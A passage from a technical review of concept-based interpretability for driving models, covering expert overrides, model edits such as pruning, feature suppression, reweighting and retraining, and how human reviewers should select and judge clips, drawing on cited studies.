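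In a highway simulator, 20 steps of feedback were enough to produce a "sporty" style that raised the average speed from 16.9 to 19.4 metres per second. Chen and colleagues write that the risk limit keeps personal preferences from overriding safety-critical responses, but the share of drives without a collision fell from 100% to 80%. A likely reason is that the limit is based only on the current moment. A rule that speeds the car up in calm traffic can leave it going too fast when another driver cuts in a few seconds later.

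### Corrections that fire in the wrong scene

In a made-up example, a scene's encoding has only two numbers. An expert has removed a phantom vehicle from a scene encoded as (4.0, 1.0), and the memory reuses corrections within a distance of 0.5. The next day, the car passes the same empty stretch. The encoding is (4.2, 1.1), at a distance of 0.22, so the memory rightly removes the phantom again. A week later, another car has broken down there. Most of the scene looks the same, and the encoding is (4.3, 1.3), still within the limit at a distance of 0.42. The memory therefore sets "stopped vehicle ahead" to 0. With the other activations as before, the risk falls to 0.11 and no alert sounds.

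The method for choosing the threshold may not prevent this. Steinmann and colleagues look for the largest threshold at which reused corrections do not reduce average accuracy over the dataset. If the lane is empty on 99 visits out of 100, a memory that always deletes the stopped vehicle meets that condition. Engineers would have to count missed hazards separately. They could also require a person to confirm any reused correction that lowers the predicted risk, since wrongly lowering it could hide an obstacle, while wrongly raising it is more likely to cause unnecessary braking.

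Reusing stored corrections becomes less reliable as scenes differ more from the training data. Steinmann and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. On images where the memory applied a correction, accuracy at classifying digits as odd or even rose from 39.9% to 60.8%, but about four in ten answers were still wrong.

Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in their driving system. When they replaced exact matching with a search for the nearest stored pattern, performance got worse because patterns with different meanings could be close together. For example, a scene whose risk differs from a stored pattern by one level in nine grid cells is at a distance of 3 from it. A scene that matches the pattern everywhere except directly ahead, where the risk has jumped from safe to critical, is at the same distance.

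Exact matching avoids this confusion, but the grid has about a billion possible patterns, so most scenes will have no exact match. For those scenes, RESPOND uses rules about parts of the grid, such as the cells in front. Even an exact match can mislead, because the grid leaves out much of the scene. Chen and colleagues calculate risk from the front point of each vehicle, which does not fully account for the length of a lorry.

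### Overrides under unfamiliar conditions

Experts are most useful when a model faces conditions it was not trained for, such as fog or a dirty camera, but some models respond poorly to correction in those conditions. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to models that let extra information bypass the concept list. Many newer designs represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one activation, so that details of the picture can make up for missing concepts. A correction changes whether the concept counts as present, but some of those details remain. If the picture is unusual, the remaining details are too, and they can spoil the prediction even after an expert has corrected every concept.

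Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding random black and white specks to pictures of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects. The newer models gained much less from corrections on the speckled pictures than on clean ones. For plain bottleneck models, accuracy on speckled and clean pictures converged as the number of corrections grew. The invented risk model would behave the same way, since its risk depends only on the four activations once an expert has set them all.

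Plain bottleneck models are less accurate when the concept list is incomplete. With a tenth of the animal concepts available, the plain model classified 76.3% of clean pictures correctly before any corrections, compared with 90.1% for a model that also uses details outside the list.

The paper's remedy is a model called MixCEM, which gives each concept a fixed part that is the same for every picture and a variable part with details of the current picture. MixCEM multiplies the variable part by 1 minus the entropy of the concept prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at an activation of 0.5 and 0 at complete certainty. It therefore keeps about 92% of the variable part at an activation of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. This works because the models were usually less certain about concepts in unfamiliar pictures. On speckled animal pictures with the short concept list, MixCEM's accuracy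 after corrections was up to about 48% better than the earlier design's, and it lost little accuracy on clean pictures.

MixCEM still does not always recover its full accuracy on unfamiliar pictures when concepts are missing. It also depends on the expert seeing what the model could not, so if glare hides whether the vehicle ahead is moving, nobody can supply the right value. A model that remains confident in fog would keep most of the misleading details, so the method offers less protection when the model reports a vehicle at 0.99 that isn't there.

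CCW-Net, the concept wrapper by Rountree and colleagues, could have a similar weakness. An expert should be able to switch a concept off safely, but switching one on also requires a suitable direction for its vector, and the encoder may supply a bad one in fog.

### Too little time in a moving car

A driver with about a second's warning of a crash may be able to brake but has no time for an override. Even RESPOND, which runs in a simulator, makes only one decision per second.

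Stored corrections avoid the delay because nobody has to intervene at the time, but they can be applied to the wrong scene. A live override is more plausible when the car has already stopped. If it is waiting behind a phantom vehicle, a remote operator might have half a minute to study the camera images and set the concept to 0. The operator would need to be very sure, since the correction would let the car drive into the space where it detected an obstacle.

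Most overrides therefore belong in offline review, where they can help locate a fault. Steinmann and colleagues point out that an error can arise in the concept encoder or in the predictor that follows it. For the stop beside the cone, an engineer could replay the recording with "approaching stopped vehicle" set to 0 on every candidate path and check whether the planner still stops. If it drives on, the stop depended on the false concept, and the engineer should look at how the encoder produced it. If the planner still stops after the engineer has corrected every concept, the fault lies in the predictor's weights or in a factor missing from the concept list.

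## Changing the model itself from expert feedback

An override corrects a single recording, and even a stored correction applies only to similar scenes. To stop a planner from braking for phantom vehicles wherever they occur, engineers have to edit the model itself. They can change the weights that turn concepts into risk, switch off a feature inside the planner, retrain on the expert's feedback, or repair a part of the system that the concepts don't cover. Rejecting a concept takes the expert seconds, while correcting labels means going through recordings one by one. Every edit affects all future scenes, including those the model already handled well.

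### Editing the weights from concepts to risk

In the invented risk model, suppose reviewers complain about alerts on a damp, empty street lined with parked cars. The activations are 0 for the pedestrian, 0 for the stopped vehicle, 0.2 for the wet road and 1.0 for the parked cars. The sum is −1.9 and the risk is 0.13, just above the alert line of 0.12. An engineer decides that parked cars count for too much and cuts their weight from 1.0 to 0.4. The sum drops to −2.5 and the risk falls to 0.08, so the alert stops.

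Another dry street has just as many parked cars, but a child is standing between two of them. The cars hide most of the child, so the activation for "pedestrian near lane" is only 0.05. With activations of 0.05, 0, 0 and 1.0, the original weights again give a sum of −1.9 and a risk of 0.13. After the edit, the risk is 0.08 and the model gives no alert.

The original model gave both streets the same risk, so no change to the parked-cars weight could have removed one alert and kept the other. Raising the pedestrian weight would bring back the warning about the child, but the weight would have to exceed 12, and then a pedestrian activation of 0.1 would set off an alert on an otherwise empty road. The engineer needs an encoder that responds more strongly to half-hidden children. In the phantom vehicle case, the parked-cars edit lowers the risk only from 0.54 to 0.45.

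Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested lasting edits of this kind with people. They fitted a concept layer and a linear predictor to an already trained image classifier, using misleading training pictures. In one scenario, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, while the test pictures had no cats. Thirty volunteers who worked in machine learning saw the ten concepts with the highest weights for the affected class and chose which to prune (set to zero weight). They didn't know about the cats and saw no accuracy figures until they finished.

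On test pictures of the affected class, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the volunteers' judgement mattered. The volunteers took about 34 seconds per scenario. Retraining the predictor on pictures without the misleading object did better, at 82.4%, but it requires such pictures. Accuracy rose from 52% to 79% for keyboards, but only from 42% to 46% for televisions, which the model had seen only next to fireplaces. All 30 volunteers improved their models on average over the nine scenarios, but only eight improved the model in every scenario.

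In a separate experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues knew the misleading concept and pruned it themselves. Accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 68.6%, and it fell in three of the ten scenarios. It reached 75.0%, and fell in none, when they also scaled up the remaining positive weights by this factor:

1 + (total of the pruned weights / total of the remaining weights)

Scaling helps a classifier because the class with the highest score is chosen, and a class that has lost a large weight rarely scores highest. A risk model has one output and a fixed alert threshold, so scaling could do harm. If an engineer pruned "parked cars" from the invented model, the scaling factor would be 1 + 1.0/5.0 = 1.2, and the phantom vehicle's contribution would grow from 2.25 to 2.7.

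Pruning also works less well when information can reach the output without passing through the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a hybrid model with a second path from the network's internal numbers to the output. In the experiment with known concepts, pruning and scaling improved this model by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the plain model, presumably because the second path still carried some of the rejected information. In the study with volunteers, the two models improved by almost the same amount.

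A long concept list causes a similar problem. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) cites a post-hoc model with about 500 non-zero weights for ten classes. Few experts would review 50 concepts per class, and if an expert deletes one of several correlated concepts, the others can preserve its influence. The paper's own method replaces each weight with a curve and forces most curves either to rise or to fall throughout. The data determine the direction, but an expert could set it instead, which would be a much milder edit than deleting a concept. For example, the expert could require that the risk never fall as "pedestrian near lane" rises.

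Pruning concepts can reduce accuracy when a model has only a short list of them. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six users prune background concepts from post-hoc models with 10 to 30 concepts. Accuracy on the hardest group of bird pictures fell from 25.8% to 13.9%. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the models had relied on the background and made little use of the birds, so pruning left them little information for classifying the pictures.

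### Suppressing a feature inside a planner

Motzkus and Bernhard edited the GTRS planner by holding three of its 256 autoencoder features at zero in every scene. The edit requires no retraining, and an engineer can undo it by switching the features back on.

They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several of the planner's predicted scores. Features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also strongly influenced several scores. None of the three features has a name, so the selection relied on measurements of the planner and not on any judgement about roads. An expert therefore has no basis for guessing which scenes the edit will make worse.

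The table shows the results on NAVSIM. The benchmark computes these scores, so they don't depend on how the planner rates its own paths.

| Score | All features active | Three features at zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended NAVSIM score | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| First-version score | 0.605 | 0.690 | +0.085 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
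| Time-to-collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The edited planner left the drivable area less often but made less progress. In the examples that Motzkus and Bernhard show, it replaced risky paths that reached far ahead with more moderate ones that kept to the lane. The benchmark's scoring favors this trade-off. Under the first-version formula, losing 0.1 of progress lowers the score by at most 0.04, while leaving the drivable area reduces it to zero. An operator whose cars already hold up traffic might not want the edit.

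The extended score is only 0.069 higher than that of the original planner, which has no autoencoder. Motzkus and Bernhard don't give the original planner's separate scores, so we can't tell how much progress it would lose.

It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard measured it on NAVSIM's evaluation data but don't say whether they chose the features on different recordings. They did split the data by whole drives when they tested how well the features encoded the car's own motion. If they used the same scenes to choose the features and measure the gain, the reported gain is probably too high.

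There is also no comparison with zeroing other features. Changing only the autoencoder's size moved the driving score more than this edit did. Zeroing many random sets of three features would show how often a gain of this size occurs by chance.

The edit did not address the fault that the analysis had explained best, because it did not suppress feature 58, the "car ahead" feature with the doubtful effect on the traffic-light score. The actual traffic-light score was almost perfect before the edit, so the benchmark could hardly have shown an improvement. The result is good evidence that suppressing features can change how a planner drives, but weaker evidence that an expert can diagnose a particular fault and remove it this way.

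### Retraining on corrected labels

Unlike a weight edit, retraining can change how the model detects a concept. Suppose labelling software has marked a clip of traffic cones as "stopped vehicle". The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is −log(activation) if the label is 1 and −log(1 − activation) if it is 0. With the wrong label, an activation of 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.11, so training has reinforced the mistake. After an annotator changes the label to 0, the same activation gives a loss of 2.30, and further training lowers the activation.

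The new training set should also contain real stopped vehicles, including some beside cones. Otherwise, the encoder could reduce its loss by detecting fewer stopped vehicles everywhere.

Corrected labels might not change how a planner with a concept wrapper drives. Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net to choose the same paths as the original planner, which still stops beside the cone. The concept classifier could learn that there is no stopped vehicle, while the reward layer learned to produce the same stop from other activations. The display would then describe the road correctly but no longer help explain the stop. To change the driving, engineers would also have to replace the original planner's choice in the relabeled clips with what a good driver did.

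Frequent retraining takes a lot of compute, so *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) derives a way to approximate the result of removing a concept without retraining. The method calculates how the encoder's trained weights would shift if one concept counted slightly more in the training loss, and uses this to estimate what training without that concept would have produced. For the predictor, it estimates the effect of setting the concept to 0 in all the training data, then deletes that concept's input. Because the method extrapolates from a small change to a complete removal, a team should check it against full retraining before relying on it for a risk model.

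### Penalising a concept the expert rejects

Sometimes the label is right and the expert objects to the model's use of the concept. "Parked cars" can be present in a street and still count for too much. Engineers can add this objection to the training loss:

loss = error on the output + λ × Σ aᵢⱼ × (∂zᵢ / ∂cᵢⱼ)²

Here cᵢⱼ is the activation of concept j in scene i, and zᵢ is the sum that enters the sigmoid. The derivative measures how much zᵢ changes when the activation changes slightly. The expert sets aᵢⱼ to 1 where the concept should not matter, and it is 0 elsewhere. The constant λ determines how much accuracy the model may lose during training to satisfy the expert's objection.

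In the invented model, the derivative for "parked cars" is its weight. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 1.0 adds 0.1 to the loss for each marked scene, and a weight of 0.4 adds 0.016. Training therefore shrinks the weight until shrinking it further would increase the prediction loss more than it reduced the penalty, and the other weights adjust at the same time. A linear predictor has only one weight per concept, so an expert's objection to parked cars in a car park also reduces their effect on predicted risk in a street full of children. A predictor that can combine concepts could learn to treat the two scenes differently.

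Enouen and Galhotra trace this kind of feedback to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, who in 2017 penalised a model's sensitivity to parts of the input that people had marked irrelevant. In 2021, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting extended the approach to neurosymbolic models, so users could object to a concept, such as an object's colour, instead of marking pixels.

The penalty applies only to the concept an expert has named. If parked cars and narrow streets usually occur together, a model can avoid the penalty by relying on one instead of the other. Enouen and Galhotra observed such a shift after simple pruning and retraining. Their post-hoc model had used "sea", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds. After they removed these background concepts and retrained it on the same pictures, it began to use "beach" and "water".

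### Changing the data behind a rejected concept

The method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data so that a rejected concept no longer helps to predict the answer. It first records the rejected concept's activation in every training picture. It then makes a copy of the data with the answers shuffled, which breaks any connection between concept and answer, and trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled examples from the real ones. If this classifier gives an example the probability η of being shuffled, the example receives the weight

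u = η / (1 − η)

In an invented set of 100 driving clips, half are dangerous. Parked cars appear in 40 of the dangerous clips and 10 of the harmless ones. After shuffling, there would be about 25 clips for each combination of dangerous or harmless, with or without parked cars. A dangerous clip with parked cars therefore has η = 25/(25 + 40), or about 0.38, and a weight of 0.625. A harmless clip with parked cars has η = 25/(25 + 10), or about 0.71, and a weight of 2.5. The dangerous and harmless clips with parked cars then each have a total weight of 25, so parked cars no longer predict danger.

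Large weights on a few examples can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some low-weight pictures. It mixes in images of rejected concepts, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water, and keeps each picture's label the same.

Enouen and Galhotra tested the whole procedure with six users. One model used image patches as concepts and the other used phrases. In the Waterbirds data, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a waterbird on land is a hard case. MetaShift contains similar misleading combinations. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over user sessions.

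| | Patches, Waterbirds | Patches, MetaShift | Phrases, Waterbirds | Phrases, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then retrained | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

An earlier method, ProtoPDebug, penalises the encoder for responding to patches that users have rejected. It barely changed the patch model's results, leaving them at 71.6% and 52.4%. In these tests, rebalancing the data worked better than penalising the concept.

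The result depends on who gives the feedback and how the team defines success. On Waterbirds, the phrase model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. In another test, on celebrity faces, a language model replaced the users. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A driving team might accept that trade-off if the worst-performing group were pedestrians at night.

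CBDebug assumes that the rejected concept has no bearing on the answer. That holds for bird pictures, since a beach doesn't change the species. But parked cars can hide children, so in the example above the method would erase a real warning sign along with any coincidental correlation in the data. Enouen and Galhotra note that experts may want to keep a "spurious" concept that they expect to perform well in practice. Before rejecting a driving concept, an expert should therefore ask whether it would be uninformative on roads outside the training set.

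### Carrying corrections back into a black-box model

A company may want to correct a planner that has no concept layer without changing its design. CW-Net trains a readable copy to imitate the original model. *Intervening in Black Box*, a 2025 conference paper by Xiong, Dong and colleagues, goes further by training the original to imitate an edited copy. Its tests use image classifiers.

They start with classes that the original model often confuses, such as two similar flowers, and fit a concept bottleneck model to reproduce its outputs for those classes. Next, they calculate which concepts counted most against the right class or in favour of a wrong one, and set their weights to zero. The edited bottleneck model then supplies the training targets for the confused classes, while a frozen version of the original supplies them for the other classes. If the original gives a total probability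 of 0.3 to the other classes, they keep that 0.3, and the edited model splits the remaining 0.7 among the confused classes.

The transfer step minimises the cross-entropy between these targets and the original model's new outputs:

loss = −Σ target probability × log(new probability)

The loss sums over all classes, so it also discourages changes to classes that nobody meant to edit. After training, the concept model is no longer needed, and the corrected classifier runs at its usual speed.

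Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average, and by 2.64 points in the best case, from 80.92% to 83.56% on a set of everyday objects. Much of this gain may depend little on which concepts were removed. When Xiong and colleagues repeated six of the tests with concepts removed at random, the average gain was 0.30 points, compared with 0.72 for the concepts their method had selected. The transfer also trained the classifier on validation pictures not used in its original training, which could improve accuracy by itself. A transfer from an unedited copy would separate the effect of these extra pictures from the effect of removing concepts.

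The method selected the concepts automatically, and no expert took part in the corrections. Afterwards, 30 paid volunteers without special knowledge judged the concepts and mostly agreed that they were cues shared by the confused classes. An expert could select the concepts instead, but nobody has shown that this would work better.

The approach also suits local repairs more than general ones. The results were fairly stable while the edit covered less than a quarter of the classes, but the copy's accuracy and the benefit dropped sharply when the edit covered all of them. For a planner, this would mean editing a narrow set of situations, such as slow approaches to cones. Because the corrected planner again has no readable concepts, engineers would have to fit a new wrapper to check whether the false "stopped vehicle" was gone.

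### Faults outside the concept layer

None of these edits could have fixed the problem in the cyclist test on the Motional track. The planner works from a list of objects and their properties supplied by the car's perception software, not directly from camera images. According to Kenny and colleagues, that software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists.

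If two scenes differ only in details of a cyclist that the input leaves out, the planner receives the same numbers for both and computes the same trajectory embeddings and concept activations. Correct labels can't help the concept classifier tell the scenes apart, because it would have to give two different answers for the same input. Changing the weights, suppressing a feature or penalising a concept can't separate the scenes either.

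The repair has to start with adding the missing cyclist features to the input. Engineers would then retrain the scene encoder to use them, and finally refit the concept classifier and the reward layer. Another round of wrapper training would not have removed the fault, because wrapper training keeps the encoder frozen.

Kenny and colleagues also mention other possible reasons for the cyclist concept's low activation. The training data may have contained too few scenes with cyclists, which would require more data, or the loss meant to give rare concepts more weight may have failed, which would require a different loss. To tell the causes apart, an engineer could first check whether the cyclist is present in the planner's input. If it is, the next step is to train a new classifier on the frozen trajectory embeddings with many cyclist examples. If this classifier can detect cyclists, the problem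 is probably in the old concept classifier; otherwise, the encoder may have discarded the information.

The table matches common findings to repairs.

| What the expert finds | Probable fault | Repair | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept is wrong in one unusual scene | Isolated error | Override | Whether it recurs |
| A concept is wrong in many similar scenes | Labels or concept encoder | Correct the labels, add examples, retrain the encoder | Real cases of the same concept |
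| All concepts are right, but one counts for too much | Predictor | Edit its weight or retrain with a penalty | Scenes where it is the only warning sign |
| A rejected concept returns under another name | Correlation in the training data | Reweight the data or collect counterexamples | The rarest combinations |
| An unnamed feature worsens several scores | Feature inside the planner | Suppress it | Recordings not used to choose it |
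| A hazard has no concept | Concept list | Add and label a concept, then retrain | False alarms from the new concept |
| A detected hazard is missing from the planner's input | Interface between perception and planner | Add the input and retrain from the scene encoder on | The planned path with backup systems ignored |
| The planned path was safe, but the car did something else | Backup system or vehicle control | Repair that software | The same manoeuvre on a test track |

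Changing the wrong part of the model can seem to help. Suppose an engineer responds to phantom vehicles by cutting the weight of "stopped vehicle ahead" from 2.5 to 1.0. In the invented street scene, the risk falls from 0.54 to 0.23, which still triggers an alert. On a clear road with a real stopped vehicle and an activation of 0.9, the risk falls from 0.32 to 0.11, and the alert disappears. The encoder still makes the same mistake, and the model now misses a hazard it used to catch. If a colleague later corrects the labels and retrains only the encoder, the weight will stay low until someone remembers why it was changed and restores it.

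## Organising the review around what experts can and cannot do

In the invented street scene, the model gave "stopped vehicle ahead" an activation of 0.9 and predicted a risk of 0.54, although the lane was empty. We now add a row of traffic cones beside that lane. Before this scene can improve the model, someone has to find the clip among thousands, show it to a reviewer, get a judgement and a second opinion, and decide what to change. The team then has to test, release and record the change. Reviewers' weaknesses vary from step to step, and the workflow has to allow for them. Most of the evidence about these weaknesses comes from tasks other than driving.

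### Selecting clips

In a hypothetical example, a fleet records 10,000 clips, of which 100 contain a real danger. The model alerts on 200 clips, 80 of them dangerous. If reviewers go through all 200 alerts, they can find the 120 false alarms, including the one beside the cones, but none of the 20 dangerous clips the model missed, because those are among the 9,800 clips without an alert.

Reviewing only alerts also biases the model toward underestimating risk. Reviewers can only confirm or reject an alert, so every correction lowers the predicted risk somewhere. After several rounds, the team would see fewer false alarms, but missed dangers could have increased without anyone noticing. Nexar's annotators work under a similar restriction, since an earlier model picks the clips they see.

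Review is usually restricted in this way because it takes so much time. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) write that people sorting the activations of automatic emergency brakes into justified and false ones take too long over each case to also label the far more frequent collision predictions that never triggered the brakes. Activations can also be spread very unevenly across types of road. When Betschinske and Peters ran a simple braking system on recorded traffic, 602 km of driving at junctions produced 169 activations that they could evaluate, while almost 36,000 km on motorways produced none, so someone reviewing those activations would learn nothing about how the system behaves on motorways.

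A team can choose clips where the model is uncertain, which here means that its risk estimate is close to the alert line of 0.12. This would select the street with the half-hidden child, at 0.13. It would miss the phantom vehicle, at 0.54, and the mattress, at 0.05, because the model's estimates for them are wrong but not close to the line.

Comparing the prediction with what happened next finds more of these errors. An alert suggests a false alarm if nobody braked and nothing appeared in the lane afterwards. The cone clip would reach a reviewer this way. Hard braking after a low predicted risk suggests a missed danger. The comparison would also have caught the cyclist test on the Motional track, because the backup system braked when the planner did not. However, it misses dangers that pass by luck, as when the child stays behind the parked car.

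Random selection is the least efficient of these methods. A random sample of 500 clips without an alert would contain one missed danger on average, and about 35% of the time it would contain none. But only random selection allows reviewers to estimate how many dangers the model misses overall. Even if they found none in 500 clips, the rate could still be 0.6%, or almost 60 missed dangers among all the fleet's clips without an alert.

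The methods work best in combination. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool for features that a sparse autoencoder found in a language model. The tool recommends which of the 16,384 features a person should label, starting with representative ones, then those near a classifier's decision boundary, and finally those on which several classifiers disagree. A classifier extends the person's labels to the remaining features. A driving team could follow a similar order and reserve a fixed share of each week's review, perhaps a fifth, for random clips. The team should not tell reviewers why it picked a clip, because a reason such as "the driver did not brake" suggests the answer.

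### Showing concepts to people

The most informative study of how people use concepts is by Bogani and colleagues, who recruited 705 lay people online. Neither task involved driving. In the first study, 363 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the second, 342 participants told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

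Participants worked alone, with the model's label, with the label and six concepts, or with six concepts they could also switch on and off to see how the label changed. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest".

| Average accuracy | No support | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
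| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds that the model classified correctly | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

With emails, all three kinds of support helped, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Concepts made a clearer difference on emails the model got wrong, where participants who saw concepts classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. With birds, both versions with concepts improved significantly on no support, but the label alone did not.

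These gains are modest. Someone who always copied the model would have scored 80%, and people with editable concepts scored only three points higher. The bird results also suggest that the support made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The rounded averages imply that unaided participants answered correctly in roughly 69% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 60% for those with editable concepts. That difference was not statistically significant, but we would expect a drop like this if people lean on a model that is usually right.

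People were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. In the email study, they changed 22% of the incorrect concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and in the bird study they changed 33% and 5%. But most of the model's concept errors remained, and in each study about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

Editing was associated with better answers only for birds. Participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not, while the figures for emails were 82% and 83%. Excluding people who never edited, accuracy with editable bird concepts was 86%, significantly higher than in the label-only group. The people who edited may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because excluding people who never edited made no such difference for emails. But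 care may help only when a concept is easy to check, so the email result does not rule out this explanation.

The paper recommends concepts that people can identify objectively. "Stopped vehicle ahead" is closer to an objective concept such as "striped chest", while "pedestrian about to cross" requires more judgement, as "time pressure" does.

Experts don't necessarily do better with the same tools. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) showed ten pictures of skin lesions to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. The model was right about seven of the pictures, and participants could adjust each concept with a slider. Seven participants did so, making 93 changes. Their changes often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnosis mostly did not improve, apparently because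 the model weighted the concepts differently from the participants.

The doctors averaged 78% accuracy, and about 78% of their answers matched the model's first diagnosis. Since the model was 70% accurate, this implies that they were wrong on roughly half of the pictures it got wrong. On pictures where they changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. But the doctors may have used the sliders when they already had doubts. The study also had no group that worked without the model, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

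The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing concepts improved the players' moves compared with seeing only the advice. Editing the concepts did not significantly improve the moves further, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit them did so. In the skin study and parts of the blackjack study, people made fewer edits as the session went on. Furby and colleagues suggest that participants had learned how the model reacted, though tiredness would produce the same decline.

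For the cone clip, the interface could therefore play the clip first, ask whether there is a stopped vehicle in the lane, and show the model's activation of 0.9 only after the reviewer answers. None of these studies tested this order, but it prevents reviewers from passing over a concept in silence, as they could if they were shown the activations and left to object. Asking about one thing at a time should also help. Kim and colleagues split their review into stages with a single question each, because people find it hard to keep several criteria in mind at once. Once the reviewer has answered, the interface should show how the correction changes the risk, since the doctors' experience suggests that people can't guess this.

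### Doubt, hindsight and the meaning of "dangerous"

The reviewer is certain that the lane beside the cones is empty. But a shape between two parked cars could be a person or a litter bin, and the model gave "pedestrian near lane" an activation of only 0.1. The reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the shape is a person.

Once the phantom vehicle is removed, the alert depends on the reviewer's answer about the shape. If the interface accepts only yes or no, the reviewer will answer no, and the risk falls to 0.09, below the alert line. If the reviewer can answer 20%, the risk is 0.13 and the alert stays on.

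*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) found that the probabilities people report can be too extreme. In the study, 89 online participants each described two bird pictures, covering 28 groups of concepts such as wing colour. They marked every plausible option and set a bar to show how likely it was. On average, their small probabilities were too low and their large ones too high. Collins and colleagues suspect that people save effort by leaving out unlikely options and rounding likely ones up to 100%. If the reviewer of the cone clip similarly reports 5% instead of 20%, the risk is 0.10 and the alert disappears after all.

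Words such as "probably" are no safer. Annotators of the original bird labels rated their certainty as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the accuracy of the corrected model sometimes depended heavily on which number the researchers substituted for "probably". The model must also be able to use uncertain answers, and models trained only on labels without uncertainty gained much less from them. Including some uncertainty in the training labels helped, but too much made the results worse.

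Human answers turned correct predictions into wrong ones often enough that Collins and colleagues argue against assuming by default that a human correction is right. Even an expert can't tell the colour of a bird's back when grass hides it, so a driving interface needs a "can't tell" button, which should leave the model's activation unchanged.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. If the clip continues past the alert and the shape turns out to be a litter bin, a reviewer will find it hard to recall how unclear it looked at the time. Betschinske and Peters warn that people may classify identical situations differently depending on how they ended. The clip should therefore stop at the alert. The reviewer can watch the rest after answering, and the team can record any change of mind separately.

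Reviewers with the same clip and the same knowledge can still interpret "Was this alert justified?" differently. Betschinske and Peters distinguish three meanings that engineers use for emergency braking. Braking can count as justified if drivers would expect it, if a measure of danger exceeded some limit, or only if a collision would have happened otherwise. If a pedestrian walks quickly towards the kerb and then stops, a driver would welcome some braking, the measured danger may or may not exceed the limit, and there would have been no collision. Reviewers could therefore give opposite answers even if they agree about everything in the video. A team has to choose one definition and state it in the question.

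Reviewers can also approve an alert for the wrong reason. Betschinske and Peters describe a braking system that reacts to a "ghost object". If something else makes the scene look tense, a person who doesn't know what triggered the brakes may rate the reaction as appropriate. In the cone clip, a reviewer who sees only "risk 0.54" might look at the shape between the cars and confirm the alert. Asking about each concept separately would reveal the false detection.

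### How far experts agree

A second reviewer should see the clip without the first one's answers. How much a second review adds depends on the question. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled road scenes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.927 on whether there was a stop sign, 0.688 on traffic density, and 0.325 on visibility at a junction.

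Judgements of risk seem to lie somewhere in the middle. In *Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), two experts watched 50 driving videos and rated on a seven-point scale whether a system's pedestrian warnings were too cautious or too bold. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.61. "Expert" here meant an average of five and a half years' driving experience, which many ordinary drivers have. In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives* (2025), four experts classified crashes from written reports. The two who agreed most gave the same answer in 74% of cases, and the pair with the next-highest agreement did so in 61%.

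Percentages like these are not comparable with kappa, because they include agreement by chance. If two reviewers each report a pedestrian in 5% of clips at random, they will still agree on about 90% of the clips. When an answer is rare, kappa can be low even when people rarely disagree. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which is about judging language models, includes a question that annotators answered yes to only 12% of the time. Their kappa was 0.41, but their agreement was 0.85 on a measure less affected by how common each answer is. Dangers are also rare, so a team should look at the clips where at least one reviewer reported one and count how often the other did too.

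Averaging several people's answers makes them more reliable. In the same work, a single annotator's grade had a reliability of 0.571, and the averages over a panel reached 0.802. If people err independently, the reliability of an average over k people is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

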